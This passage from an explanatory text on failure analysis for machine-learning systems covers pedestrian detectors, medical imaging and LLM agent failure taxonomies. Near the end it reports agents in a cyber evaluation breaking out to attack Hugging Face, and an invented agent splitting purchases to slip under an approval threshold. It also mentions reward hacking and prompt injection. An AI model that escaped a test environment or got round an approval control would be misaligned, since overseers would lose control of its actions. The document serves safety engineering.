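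Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply this to a car travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour, towards another car that has stopped. The car brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, and should stop 5 metres short of the other car after 15 seconds. If necessary, it can brake eight times harder. The analysis divides the 15 seconds into 150 steps and goes through the system in this order:

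1. *The vehicle.* How long must braking be interrupted before the cars can touch? The shortest such interruption lasts 1.97 seconds in total, which the analysis rounds down to 19 steps.
2. *The driving policy*, the rule that decides how hard to brake. If its input shows a clear road, it does not brake. Each step in which the tracker reports no car therefore causes one step without braking, and the dangerous pattern at the tracker's output is also 19 or more steps.
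3. *The tracker.* It drops an object only after a set number of consecutive missed detections. It can hide some of the detector's misses but never adds any, so 19 missing steps at its output require at least 19 misses by the detector.
4. *The detector.* Here the backward reasoning stops, because nobody can work out which of all possible images would make a neural network miss a car. The team has to measure how often the pattern occurs.

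A short calculation reproduces the 1.97 seconds. Let *v* be the car's speed when the interruption begins and τ its length in seconds. The car wrongly treats the road as clear, so it speeds up at 1 metre per second squared, then brakes as hard as it can when the obstacle reappears. The cars touch if

vτ + τ²/2 + (v + τ)²/16 ≥ v²/2 + 5

The first two terms are the distance travelled during the interruption, and the third is the distance needed to stop afterwards. The right-hand side is the gap between the cars when the interruption began. The smallest τ that satisfies the condition is about 1.97, when *v* is about 2.5 metres per second. At that speed, the car is eight metres from the obstacle and has almost stopped.

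Longer interruptions allow faster collisions. If an interruption lasts up to 2.29 seconds, the impact speed can't exceed 5.3 metres per second, which falls in the lowest of four injury classes. If it lasts more than 3.57 seconds, the impact speed can exceed 10.3 metres per second, which falls in the highest. These classes describe belted people in the front seats of the moving car, so a team working on the pedestrian crossing would need different ones.

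Real interruptions may be split into several gaps. In one example, two gaps in braking totalling 4 seconds lead to a collision at 6 metres per second, but a single gap of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore assume the worst timing and count only the total interruption. In this scenario, fewer than 19 misses in 150 frames cannot cause a collision, whenever they occur.

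The guarantee does not hold in reverse, because 19 or more misses may be harmless. A detector that missed one frame in five, as the pedestrian detector may, would miss about 30 of the 150 frames, well above the limit. If those misses were isolated, the tracker would bridge them all and the car would brake normally. A team with such a detector would need a narrower pattern that counts only runs of misses too long for the tracker to bridge.

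To estimate the risk from the pattern, the team tests the detector under different conditions, such as fog or an unusual type of vehicle. It then multiplies the probability of the pattern in each condition by how often the car meets that condition. For example, if the pattern occurs on one foggy approach in 10,000, and the car makes 50 foggy approaches every 1,000 kilometres, it will occur about once in 200,000 kilometres. This gives a failure rate for a specific sequence of errors, which a signer can compare with an acceptance criterion.

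This method connects the detector's errors to harm more closely than the other output-based methods do. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also checked their simplified braking rule in simulation and found it adequate. But the basic example assumes that the car knows its speed and the obstacle's distance perfectly and reacts without delay. With any delay, the detector could safely miss fewer frames. The analysis also covers only scenarios that someone has thought of, and the team must repeat it for each one.

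### Starting from the development process

A team can't tell from a list of wrong outputs which of its own mistakes produced them. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies the process FMEA to building a model. The worksheet lists steps such as collecting data instead of manufacturing steps such as fitting a seal. The method has eleven steps, with 37 potential failures in all. The table gives one failure for each step.

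| Step | Example of a failure | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The requests leave out data that the model needs | Define the problem clearly |
| 2. Collect data | Collection takes so long that the season changes | Set limits on season and time of day |
| 3. Ingest data | Incomplete or inaccurate data enter the database | Automate the transfer |
| 4. Validate data | Outliers or duplicates go unnoticed | Check for anomalies automatically |
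| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standardise the cleaning |
| 6. Train model | The model fits its training examples too closely | Test it on different subsets of the data |
| 7. Tune model | Irrelevant inputs make the model less accurate | Select the useful inputs |
| 8. Analyze model | The team relies on a single measure of performance | Use several measures |
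| 9. Deploy model | Engineers cannot undo a bad update | Keep a way back to an earlier release |
| 10. Validate model | The test set does not represent real use | Test with real-world data |
| 11. Analyze model feedback | Performance drifts and nobody notices | Monitor for drift |

The worksheet also has guide words, and the sample rows for preprocessing use three of them: "missing" for poorly handled missing values, "incorrect" for wrongly scaled data, and "too little" for inadequate preparation of the model's inputs. The suggested controls don't always fit. For wrongly scaled data, the suggested control is to automate the design of inputs, which could repeat the same scaling error. For inadequate inputs, it is to document the changes made to the data, which would help engineers find the problem later but would not prevent it.

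The method ranks its rows by risk priority number. Suppose the request for training images leaves out people in dark coats. The team might rate this 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which gives a risk priority number of 240. The detection rating is high because the same request probably shaped the test set, which would then have the same gap. One of the method's controls is to have a second team collect a separate set of images for the final test. That might lower the detection rating to 3 and the risk priority number to 90.

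The score has the same weaknesses here as in car making, and the ratings it is based on are harder to check. A factory can count how often a worker fits the wrong seal, but few organisations record how often a team forgets a kind of image or what happened as a result.

Five of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, a truck-automation company, and the sixth works at TÜV Rheinland, a certifier. Their experience probably explains why the template is practical and uses a format safety assessors already know. Both employers could benefit commercially if assessors accepted it. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that the method can address many, if not all, of the activities that the main standards for self-driving vehicles require or recommend. But they report no outcome data, such as fewer errors in a model or failures caught before release, and leave a proof of concept to future work. They note that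 the inventors of the classification FMEA did apply theirs to an automated-driving case.

### One step in a hospital's workflow

A hospital that buys a trained model usually can't inspect how the vendor built it. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) instead treat the model as one step in the hospital's own work, using a method from radiation therapy, where clinics already manage complicated equipment that can seriously injure patients. Staff map the whole process, carry out an FMEA of each step, build a fault tree and then decide which checks to add.

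Their example is a model that marks possible tumours on a scan, which a doctor then interprets. Each failure gets three ratings from 1 to 10:

- *Occurrence* runs from less than 0.01 percent of cases to more than 5 percent.
- *Severity* runs from no effect to catastrophic.
- *Lack of detectability* runs from less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the failure goes unnoticed to more than 1 in 5.

In the sample worksheet, a hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, and an unsuitable input, such as a type of scan the model was not meant for, scores 2 × 5 × 3 = 30. A model that is not *robust*, meaning that small differences in the scan can change its answer, scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, the highest in the worksheet. Its detectability rating is the maximum because the first round of the analysis ignores any checks the hospital already has.

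In the fault tree, a wrong prescription requires both a wrong answer from the model and a doctor who fails to notice it. If the doctor's review is reliable, the staff can lower the detectability rating. Lowering it from 10 to 2, for example, would reduce the score from 240 to 48 without any change to the model. Relying on the doctor's review is a sensible way to use an unreliable component, but only if the doctor examines the scan independently. A hurried doctor who looks mainly at the places the model has marked will tend to miss the tumours the model missed.

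Mercolli and colleagues tested one part of this argument by using scans from 131 patients to train a model to outline the liver. Its outlines matched the correct ones well on images kept out of training. When the researchers added faint noise, calculated from the model's weights to cause an error, the outlines became clearly worse, although the scans looked almost the same to a person. Good test results therefore do not establish robustness. The researchers recommend that hospitals run their own tests, including such altered images, periodically and after every vendor update.

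They did not test the worksheet. They describe its scores as generic, warn against using them as a reference, and question whether multiplying the ratings makes sense. The ratings are also not fully consistent. In the doctor's step, a faulty answer from the model has an occurrence rating of 6, but no cause listed in the model's own step has a rating above 4.

The scales also work better for rare failures than for the ongoing error rate of a learned component. A model that is wrong in 6 percent of cases gets the same occurrence rating, 10, as one that is wrong in 30 percent. Similarly, a failure that escapes notice a quarter of the time gets the same top detectability rating as one that always escapes notice. A hospital using these scales would need to record the measured error rates next to the ratings.

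### Starting from the layers

A neural network processes its input in a series of *layers*, each performing a fairly simple calculation on the output of the one before. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes HILLS, a method that includes these layers in the analysis. HILLS applies guide words at three levels: the whole system, the development process and the inside of the model. The paper's example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find a dock.

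One entry at the system level is no data arriving from the camera, which could send the vehicle off course. The remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound. One entry at the development level is a wrong label, which comes from human error and lowers the model's accuracy. Qi and colleagues call the problems that result from wrong labels and faulty layers *latent hazards* because neither can damage anything directly.

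Inside the model, the analysts treat each layer of a small network as a separate item, but group the layers of a larger one into blocks. One such entry concerns a *pooling layer*, which shrinks an image by merging neighbouring values:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Item | Feature extraction, the block that picks out useful patterns in the image |
| Deviation | Wrong extraction |
| Latent hazard | The model loses information from the image |
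| Cause | An unsuitable setting in a pooling layer |
| Remedy | Choose a different type of pooling, or check whether the layer is necessary |

For a valve, the next column would give the effect on the reactor, but it is hard to fill in for a pooling layer because the layer affects every image. Some of the information lost is irrelevant, and later layers may make up for the rest. Readers can't tell from the entry whether or when the vehicle will miss the dock.

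Qi and colleagues try two ways of linking the levels. In the first, analysts look for entries with the same guide word, such as "no action" for the system and "no localisation" in the development process, and ask whether one causes the other. Qi and colleagues admit that this works only in the ideal case where the analysts happen to choose matching words. The second uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that assigns probabilities to the links between causes and effects. But they give only illustrative probabilities in their example, and describe applying such a network in practice as an open challenge. Their case study shows that a team can fill in the tables, but it doesn't compare them with failures of the real vehicle.

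An entry about a layer can still be useful as a hypothesis. Suppose a pedestrian 50 metres away is 32 pixels tall in the image, and the detector has four pooling layers that each halve the height. After the last pooling layer, the pedestrian is only two cells tall. The team might suspect that the detector will miss distant people, especially children, and test this by measuring the miss rate at different heights. If the rate rises sharply below 32 pixels, the layer's entry gives a possible cause for the "missed" row. If not, the team can drop the entry. HILLS allows a team to stop before the layer level if it has already dealt with all the hazards at the other two levels.

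### One failure on six lists

The methods differ most clearly in how they would record the woman in the dark coat. For the medical-imaging FMEA, the table treats the detector as if it were the hospital's model.

| Method | Where the list starts | Likely entry for the woman in the dark coat | What its authors tried it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification FMEA | Confusions between classes | Pedestrian taken for background | An automated-driving case |
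| Molloy and McDermid's guide words | Information passed to the decision-making part | "No", caused by incorrect interpretation of camera data | Sample tables for driving functions |
| MoSAFE | Dangerous behaviour of the vehicle | Too many missed frames during one approach | Braking for a stopped car, with simulation |
| ML FMEA | Steps in building the model | A data request that left out dark clothing | No reported application |
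| Medical-imaging FMEA | Steps in using the model | A non-robust model | A generic workflow with illustrative scores |
| HILLS | System, development and layers | Incomplete data, or a layer that loses faint contrasts | An underwater vehicle |

The output-based lists are best for judging severity, because an analyst can trace how a missing bounding box affects braking, but they are poor at explaining why the box is missing. The ML FMEA identifies a specific mistake that the team can correct, but not how many pedestrians the mistake puts at risk. It can also miss a failure that occurs even though everyone followed good practice. The medical-imaging FMEA finds weaknesses in the checks around the model, but its single row for the model hides nearly all the differences between kinds of error.

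Most of these methods also barely cover the camera that supplies the network's images. The team needs a list of camera failures too, and an ordinary FMEA works well for this. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) uses one to study how camera failures affect self-driving cars.

A team with limited time would probably do best to start with the output rows and use MoSAFE to find how many misses the car can tolerate. It could then link each serious row to the development steps that might have caused it, and look inside the network only where it has a specific suspicion. For the woman in the dark coat, it would link the missing box to the data request. After collecting the new images and retraining, the team would test the same output row again and compare the runs of misses with the limit from MoSAFE. None of the six methods identifies dark clothing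 by itself, so someone on the team has to think of it or notice it among the detector's errors.

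## Failure lists for language models and AI agents

The pedestrian detector has one job, so one sentence fills the function column of its worksheet, but a language model might draft a contract for one user and correct a computer program for the next. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it search files, run code or place orders. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such agents can work in almost any domain. Researchers have still published lists of how agents fail, though most of these lists aren't tied to a particular job.

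### The missing first column

"Do what the user asks" is a poor entry for the function column. The matching failure mode, "does not do what the user asks", is as uninformative as "incorrect output" was for the detector, and it counts a proper refusal as a failure. Whether an output is a failure also depends on its use. An invented court case is a serious fault in a legal brief, but a novelist may want one.

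Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, name the lack of an agreed definition of failure as one of the field's main challenges. Their own definition covers the process as well as the answer, so an agent fails if it reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning or an unauthorised action, and succeeds if it lacks evidence, stops and refers the matter to a person. A test that only compares answers with a key would score both cases wrongly.

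Without a function, the analyst can't fill in the effects either. Pan and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The supplier of a general-purpose model cannot trace an error to what a customer pays for a ticket, because it does not know that an airline will use the model to answer questions about fares.

The airline does know. Pan and colleagues suggest giving each agent an operating procedure like a human operator's, with permitted tools, forbidden actions, conditions for stopping and steps that need a person's approval. If the airline's procedure is to "quote only the fare rules now in force", the failure modes are fairly easy to list: the assistant quotes an old rule, invents one or leaves out a deadline. The worksheet item is then the airline's assistant, and the language model is one part of it.

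### Lists that experts compiled

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) listed 17 failures before agents of this kind existed. Eleven are attacks, such as planting bad training data, and six are unintended. The paper defines an unintended failure as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", which includes the correct but harmful outputs that an ordinary FMEA can miss.

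Siva Kumar and colleagues warned that their list might be incomplete. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2019) proposed a more modest title for the list, "A Brief List of Some Failure Modes in Machine Learning". That title would have been accurate, but the list was still useful. Microsoft, where two of the researchers worked, used it to give its engineers a standard way to check machine-learning systems for threats before deployment.

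Microsoft later extended this work to agents, as its *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) explains. Microsoft drew the entries in its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* from an FMEA of existing agents and designs it expected in future. An FMEA can therefore list failures before anyone has seen them, although this one covered general kinds of agent rather than one product. Microsoft published an update, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), in June 2026 after a year of *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately attack a system.

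Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, draws fifteen modes from published research and groups them by where they arise.

| Where the failure arises | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | *Hallucination* (fluent but false statements); self-contradiction; plans that stall or loop; overconfidence; ignored task constraints |
| Inputs and context | Ambiguous prompts; *prompt injection* (hidden instructions in untrusted text); lost context; unfamiliar subject matter; conflicting instructions |
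| The surrounding system | Wrong tool calls; tools that break; communication breakdowns between agents; outputs that violate business rules; cost cutting that lowers accuracy |

Vinay stresses that many of these failures give no signal. For example, a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long conversation it may lose the user's first instructions and continue without warning. The Department of Defense's 1980 standard requires pairing such hidden failures with a second failure, which Vinay's list does not do.

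Reid and colleagues do consider combinations, for organisations that run several agents together. They describe six failure modes:

- *Cascading reliability failures.* A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and the purchasing, production and transport agents all act on the wrong number.
- *Communication failures.* An engineering agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and a public-relations agent announces that the power is back.
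- *Monoculture collapse.* Five fraud-detection agents share the same underlying model and miss the same fraud.
- *Conformity bias.* Agents repeat and strengthen one another's errors until they reach a false consensus.
- *Deficient theory of mind.* One agent orders extra stock for a surge in demand while another raises the price, because neither allows for what the other will do.
- *Mixed motives.* An agent that must keep shelves full works against one that must keep spending low.

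These examples are all invented, but they are specific enough to use as prompts in an analysis. Monoculture collapse is a new version of the shared failure that NASA's redundancy screen C was meant to catch. If five agents each miss one fraud in ten and their misses are independent, all five will miss the same fraud once in 100,000 cases, but if they tend to miss the same kinds of fraud, that may happen nearly one time in ten.

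Pan and colleagues present their own list of twelve failure modes in a table they call an *AI-FMEA*. The modes include drift in the input data, brittleness, overconfidence, hallucination, unsound reasoning and poisoned memory. For each mode, they give the typical causes, the signals that might reveal it and some controls. The row for unsafe actions, for instance, lists vague procedures and excessive permissions as causes, attempts to use credentials as a signal, and a separate check on every action as a control.

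The table also assigns each mode to one or more of four levels: a technical component, the agent's working loop, its conduct, or the network of agents and people around it. But it has no columns for function, effects or severity. A team could use it as a checklist of causes and controls, but would still have to do most of the FMEA.

### Counting reported failures

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) built the failure list in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* from 397 records of individual failures in research papers and 1,196 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems with it. They first labelled the failures from the papers, merging labels that meant the same thing and splitting labels that covered failures needing different fixes. They then applied the labels to the GitHub records, adding a new one only when several records showed a mechanism that no existing label covered.

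The resulting list has 65 failure types in 16 families. Each GitHub record also has labels for who or what was mainly responsible, the stage of the work and the capability involved. The stages run from the model's training, through understanding the goal, planning and carrying out the task, to the final answer. The capabilities are perception, learning, reasoning, acting, self-regulation and interaction.

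The label for responsibility is particularly useful because the same symptom can have different causes, and an engineer would look for the fix in a different place for each. Suppose an agent's request to an outside program fails. If the agent invented part of the request, the failure is *agentic*. If the request was valid but the program was down, it is *non-agentic*. If the program returned garbled data and the agent did not check it, the failure is *mixed*.

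One person did most of the labeling, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 as second reviewer. To check the labels, another person independently labeled 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 records from papers. Li and colleagues measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the type of failure, kappa was 0.65 on the GitHub sample and 0.72 on the papers. For the other three labels, it was between 0.61 and 0.79.

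These values are respectable for such a long list, but they leave a lot of disagreement. If two people would agree on one failure in ten by chance, a kappa of 0.65 means they chose the same type for about 69 percent of the failures. In a pilot, before Li and colleagues clarified the definitions, kappa was only 0.3 to 0.4. A company that adopts the list without similar training may get counts that depend heavily on who classifies the failures.

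The two sources gave very different pictures:

| Failure type | Share of records from papers | Share of records from GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Outside program or tool fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Badly formatted input | 0% | 5.4% |
| Unsafe code execution | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Misinterpreted perception | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Poor planning | 8.1% | 0.7% |

The gap may be due as much to how failures are reported as to the agents themselves. A broken connection produces an error message that a programmer can paste into a report, while a poor plan may leave no obvious trace. Li and colleagues warn against reading the shares as rates of failure in use. Nobody recorded how many times the same agents worked, so the counts can't be converted into failure rates.

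They also tested the finished list on 12 later papers, and 68 of the 69 failures fitted an existing type. The exception, "context collapse", may need its own type. This is a good result, but the test covered only papers, and the GitHub records had already shown how much papers leave out. Statisticians can also use such counts to estimate how many types are still missing.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) used a smaller but more controlled sample of 900 runs by three models on ten office-style tasks with files and databases. Roig read every run by hand and found four recurring patterns. The agents guessed at a database's structure instead of inspecting it, replaced missing items with plausible substitutes, let irrelevant data mislead them, and broke down on demanding tasks. The successful runs are also on record, so failure rates can be calculated, but only for those tasks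 and models.

### Is hallucination a mode, a cause or an effect?

Some entries match across three of the lists, but often only loosely.

| What goes wrong | Vinay | Pan and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool stops working | External tool failure | Tool or environment failure | External API or tool failure |
| The agent calls a tool wrongly | Tool or API invocation error | No separate row | Tool misuse |
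| The input is unlike the training data | Domain mismatch | Distribution or concept drift | Generalization failure |
| The plan is poor | Planning collapse and looping | Unsound reasoning | Planning failure |

Only the broken tool is a close match. Drift, for example, means that conditions change over time, while a domain mismatch can exist on the first day. Li and colleagues also compared their list with MAST, a list of 14 failure modes for groups of agents, and 63 percent of their GitHub failures had no counterpart in it. This is partly because MAST covers a narrower subject, with finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

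Hallucination is harder to classify because sources treat it variously as a failure mode, an effect or a cause. Vinay lists it as a failure mode, as do Pan and colleagues. Li and colleagues group it with the harms and visible outcomes that earlier lists describe, which makes it closer to an effect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures, describes hallucination as able to turn into an incorrect tool call, which makes it a cause. Reid and colleagues describe agents that invent missing details when they receive an ambiguous message, which makes hallucination an effect.

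All of them can be right, because the answer depends on the item being analysed. If the item is the language model, and its function is to make statements that its sources support, hallucination is the failure mode. If the item is the whole agent, the failure mode may be an order sent to a nonexistent supplier, with hallucination as the cause. If the item is the form users fill in to make requests, a vague request is the failure mode and hallucination is one of its effects. The bent brush card in the window motor moved between columns in the same way, but its analysts had stated which part they were analysing.

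Other entries are easier to classify. Two of Vinay's modes, ambiguous prompts and conflicting instructions, are causes, and so are the hostile web pages and documents that Pan and colleagues call "agent traps". "Incomplete testing", on the 2019 list, is a developer mistake. A cascade is the spread of an effect through the system.

This mixing does little harm in a checklist, where a cause can be as useful a reminder as a failure mode, but it matters when someone counts failures. An ambiguous prompt might lead to an invented detail and then to a wrong tool call, and Vinay's list has a separate entry for each. Three analysts could record the same event under three headings, or one analyst could count it three times. Li and colleagues avoid this by recording each event once, under one main type.

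### Severity and frequency

None of these general lists gives both a tested severity rating and a rate of failure in use. Li and colleagues count failures but do not rate their severity. Vinay gives neither for the fifteen modes, and the AI-FMEA has no scores. Siva Kumar and colleagues refer engineers to a companion document that rates security weaknesses as, for example, critical or important. Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to rate severity, because it depends on what its agents do.

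*Trustworthy Agentic AI* gives severity ratings but describes them as illustrative judgements that nobody has validated. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has a language model read the log of each run and score every error from 0 to 10. Those scores describe errors that have already happened, whereas an FMEA rates the worst that could follow from a failure. Younus and colleagues found reports that older language models scored severity inconsistently, so the scores would need checking against human judgement.

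Frequency alone is a poor guide to what to fix first. Pan and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one run out of 1,000. Repairing the damage costs $10 in 99% of those cases and $1 million in the other 1%. The average violation then costs about $10,010, and the risk is about $10 per run. Without the rare case, it would be about one cent. Broken connections have the highest GitHub count in Li and colleagues' study, but if they only stop the job, they may contribute much less risk than a failure that occurs a hundred times less often.

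### An incident as a test of the earlier lists

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI described the attack the following month in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Some failure lists from before July 2026 have entries broad enough to cover the attack.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from February 2026, has the closest match, an error type for attempts to access restricted resources. The 2019 list includes "side effects", where a system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal, and gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. It also includes "reward hacking", which would apply if the agents attacked the company to get a better score.

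Reid and colleagues describe a case similar to the attack. In their example of mixed motives, an agent splits a large order into purchases of $9,999 to avoid an approval rule that starts at $10,000. The agent gets around a control to improve its own results, but the damage stays inside the company. Roig's four patterns do not cover the attack, which is unsurprising because they were drawn from office-style tasks.

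So this type of failure was on record, but these entries would have given little warning. "Side effects" covers both a broken vase and a break-in at another company, and would not lead anyone to check the network connections of a test environment. Pan and colleagues published their table in September 2026, after the attack, and it has a row for "evaluation-containment failure". The row lists causes such as weakened safeguards and an unintended route out of the test environment, and controls such as a list of permitted destinations and automatic isolation. A team can act on that row, but it was written after the incidents were known.

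A team could have written a similar row earlier by applying the old entry to its own test and asking what the agent could reach from that network and what would happen if it went there. A general taxonomy cannot provide the answers because they depend on the specific system, so the team has to analyze that system before using it.

### One system

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, applied severity levels from safety engineering to an agent that checks financial documents for an audit. They ran it 220 times on 120 invented sets of documents, 100 of which also had a version with a planted error. The agent was unfinished. It identified each document's type but did not pass the type to the next stage, which read every document as an invoice. The agent reported none of the planted errors.

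Automatic monitors produced 10,453 findings about these runs. The method sent the 243 rated "critical" to people and left the other 10,210, rated "marginal", to automatic tracking, which cut the number of findings people had to review by a factor of 43. But 220 of the 243 arose because the test software counted hidden files as documents. The invoice fault accounted for 10,057 findings, all rated marginal, so none went to a person.

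Boston and colleagues define "critical" to include missing significant findings, and the invoice fault helped make the system miss all of them. The team had suggested a severity for each monitor in advance, and each finding received its monitor's severity. The experiment therefore shows that severity labels can sort findings quickly, but not that the labels were right. A point in favour of the monitoring is that the invoice fault produced almost the same findings on every run, and Boston and colleagues treat that regularity as the diagnosis.

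An FMEA made before the first run would start with the part and follow the failure upward. An illustrative row for the invoice fault might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Field extractor |
| Function | Read the fields that belong to each type of document |
| Failure mode | Reads every document as an invoice |
| Cause | The document type does not reach the extractor |
| Next higher effect | Later stages receive missing or wrong values |
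| End effect | The auditor relies on a check that cannot find errors |
| Severity | Critical |

An analyst using a taxonomy could have thought to consider lost context or badly formatted input at this point. But the analyst can find the cause only in the design of this system, and the severity depends on what the auditor will do with the result.

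## Whether the list for a learned component can be complete

Every failure list so far depended on someone thinking of a failure or noticing one. Whoever signs for the remaining risk will want to know whether anything is missing. That depends on what "complete" means.

### Two kinds of completeness

A list has *completeness of types* if every possible failure falls under some entry. For the pedestrian detector, three entries are enough, because its output for any image is correct, wrong or absent. Correct output needs an entry because it can still cause harm, as it did with the old lane lines.

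This kind of completeness is easy to achieve because it requires no knowledge of the detector. The same three entries would apply to a thermostat or a tax program. They don't help an engineer decide whether to add radar, collect more images or make the car approach crossings more slowly. Salay and colleagues' single failure mode has the same limitation, and even separate rows for missed, false, misplaced and late boxes don't identify the conditions in which a miss is likely.

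A list has *completeness of conditions* if it also states every circumstance in which each failure occurs. A reader could use such a list to predict, for every input in the operating domain, whether the detector will fail. The list should describe circumstances the car could recognise and respond to, such as heavy rain after dusk, because an entry like "the detector misses the pedestrians it misses" is true but useless.

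If the list is complete only in its types of failure, the signer accepts that the detector may miss people. Listing every condition under which it may miss them limits this acceptance to those conditions, which is much closer to what the signer of a valve's retention rationale accepts.

### The argument against complete conditions

The case against ever having such a list for a large learned component has four premises:

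1. A complete bottom-up list needs parts with known local functions.
2. A network's parts are its neurons and weights, and these have no function that anyone has specified and that stays the same after retraining.
3. Nobody can check the inputs one by one.
4. Without a full specification, failure itself is only partly defined.

If the premises hold, engineers can neither build the list from the network's parts nor replace it with an exhaustive test, for which they would also have to know the right answer for every input. There is a serious objection to each premise, and some of the objections succeed for small networks.

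### Conventional parts lack proof too

Nobody has proved that the failure list for a conventional machine is complete. The Shuttle's list, for example, omitted the stuck autopilot button. *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment* (Sun, Gautham and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that analyse safety with computer models of a design. It concludes that such a model can organise hazards and causes and trace them through the design, but cannot identify them. Identifying them is exploratory work that relies heavily on experts' knowledge. The paper also finds that researchers have paid less attention to failures that spread between parts with no designed connection, as when an engine bursts.

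This objection is correct, so premise 1 is too strong if it implies that valve lists are complete. But engineers can use a valve's known parts and functions to look for gaps. They can check the worksheet against the parts list, and they can reason from a few tests to the conditions between them. For example, if a valve opens properly at 90 degrees and at 110, it will almost certainly open at 100.

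This kind of reasoning is much harder to justify for a network, because a tiny change to an image can change the network's answer. The objection doesn't refute the weaker premise that engineers need known local functions to *check* a bottom-up list for gaps, and that premise is enough for the argument.

### What the neurons do

Developers of aircraft software normally trace each piece of it to a requirement. According to *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation from the aerospace company Collins Aerospace, they cannot do this for a neural network because its layers, neurons and weights do not represent design choices traceable to specific requirements.

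The main objection comes from *interpretability*, the study of what the internal parts of a trained network do. If researchers could assign a function to every part, an analyst could fill in the worksheet from the bottom up. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby report progress in linking learned concepts to specific clusters of neurons, but judge this to be "some way from the understanding required for assurance". Their judgement dates from July 2024, so it does not cover newer methods.

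However, any method would have to do more than label parts of the network. Suppose researchers find a cluster of neurons in the pedestrian detector that responds to human legs. An analyst could add a row for it, with "does not respond to visible legs" as the failure mode and a missing bounding box as the possible effect. The row might explain why the detector misses people in long coats. But the analyst would still need to know in which images the cluster fails to respond, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. The label is also based on the images the researchers tried, and unlabelled clusters may contribute to the same bounding box. If the detector were retrained, someone would have to find the cluster again.

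Cofer lists a more modest technique, which looks for patterns of neuron activity that imply a desirable output. If an image produces one of these patterns, engineers know the output will be desirable. This is useful, but it gives them only a partial list of conditions for success. It leaves everything outside that list unexplained, so it falls short of a list of failure conditions.

### Why test coverage does not help

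Engineers check whether their tests of ordinary software have left anything out by measuring *structural coverage*, the share of the program's structure that the tests have exercised. The most critical aircraft software must meet a strict version called *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). Suppose a program opens the cooling valve if the reactor is hot and the pump is running. The tests must include cases where the program decides to open the valve and cases where it decides not to, make each condition both true and false, and show that each condition can change the decision by itself.

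Coverage is useful because programmers write separate branches for separate purposes. If the tests check every requirement but never reach some branch, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains something nobody intended.

A neural network's code has very few branches. It performs much the same additions and multiplications on every image, so a single photograph may exercise almost all the code. Researchers have therefore tried counting neurons instead, and commonly require the tests to activate every neuron at least once. In the NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe finds this criterion easy to meet but not very meaningful.

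For example, if one image activates five neurons in a ten-neuron network and a second image activates the other five, the two tests reach 100 percent coverage. But ten neurons can be active or inactive in 1,024 combinations, and the tests have tried only two. Coverage also cannot reveal missing requirements or insufficient data, as Cofer notes. A test set with no dark coats can still activate every neuron in the pedestrian detector.

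### When the whole car is one component

In the running example, an analyst can at least list failures where one component passes information to the next. An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into steering commands, so it has no handoffs between components.

Salay and colleagues argue that an end-to-end network removes the component level of the design. The network still has layers, but they form a general-purpose structure, and training determines what it does. The worksheet then has only one item, with the function of driving the car and the failure mode of driving it badly. A designer could make the network produce boxes as an extra output, but the steering might not depend on them.

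The same problem can arise in a conventional design if one learned component does too much. ISO 26262 limits the size of software components to prevent this, but Salay and colleagues point out that engineers have trouble judging how complex an opaque network is. They also cite research showing that an end-to-end system can need exponentially more training data than one with a programmed architecture. The choice of design therefore affects how detailed a failure list can be.

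### Counting the inputs

If the parts don't provide a list, engineers can't make one by testing every input, because there are too many. A greyscale image 100 pixels wide and 100 high, with 256 shades of grey, has 256^10,000 possible values, or about 10^24,082. A billion computers that each tested a trillion images a second since the beginning of the universe would have tested fewer than 10^39. A car's camera usually produces larger images, in colour, which have even more possible values.

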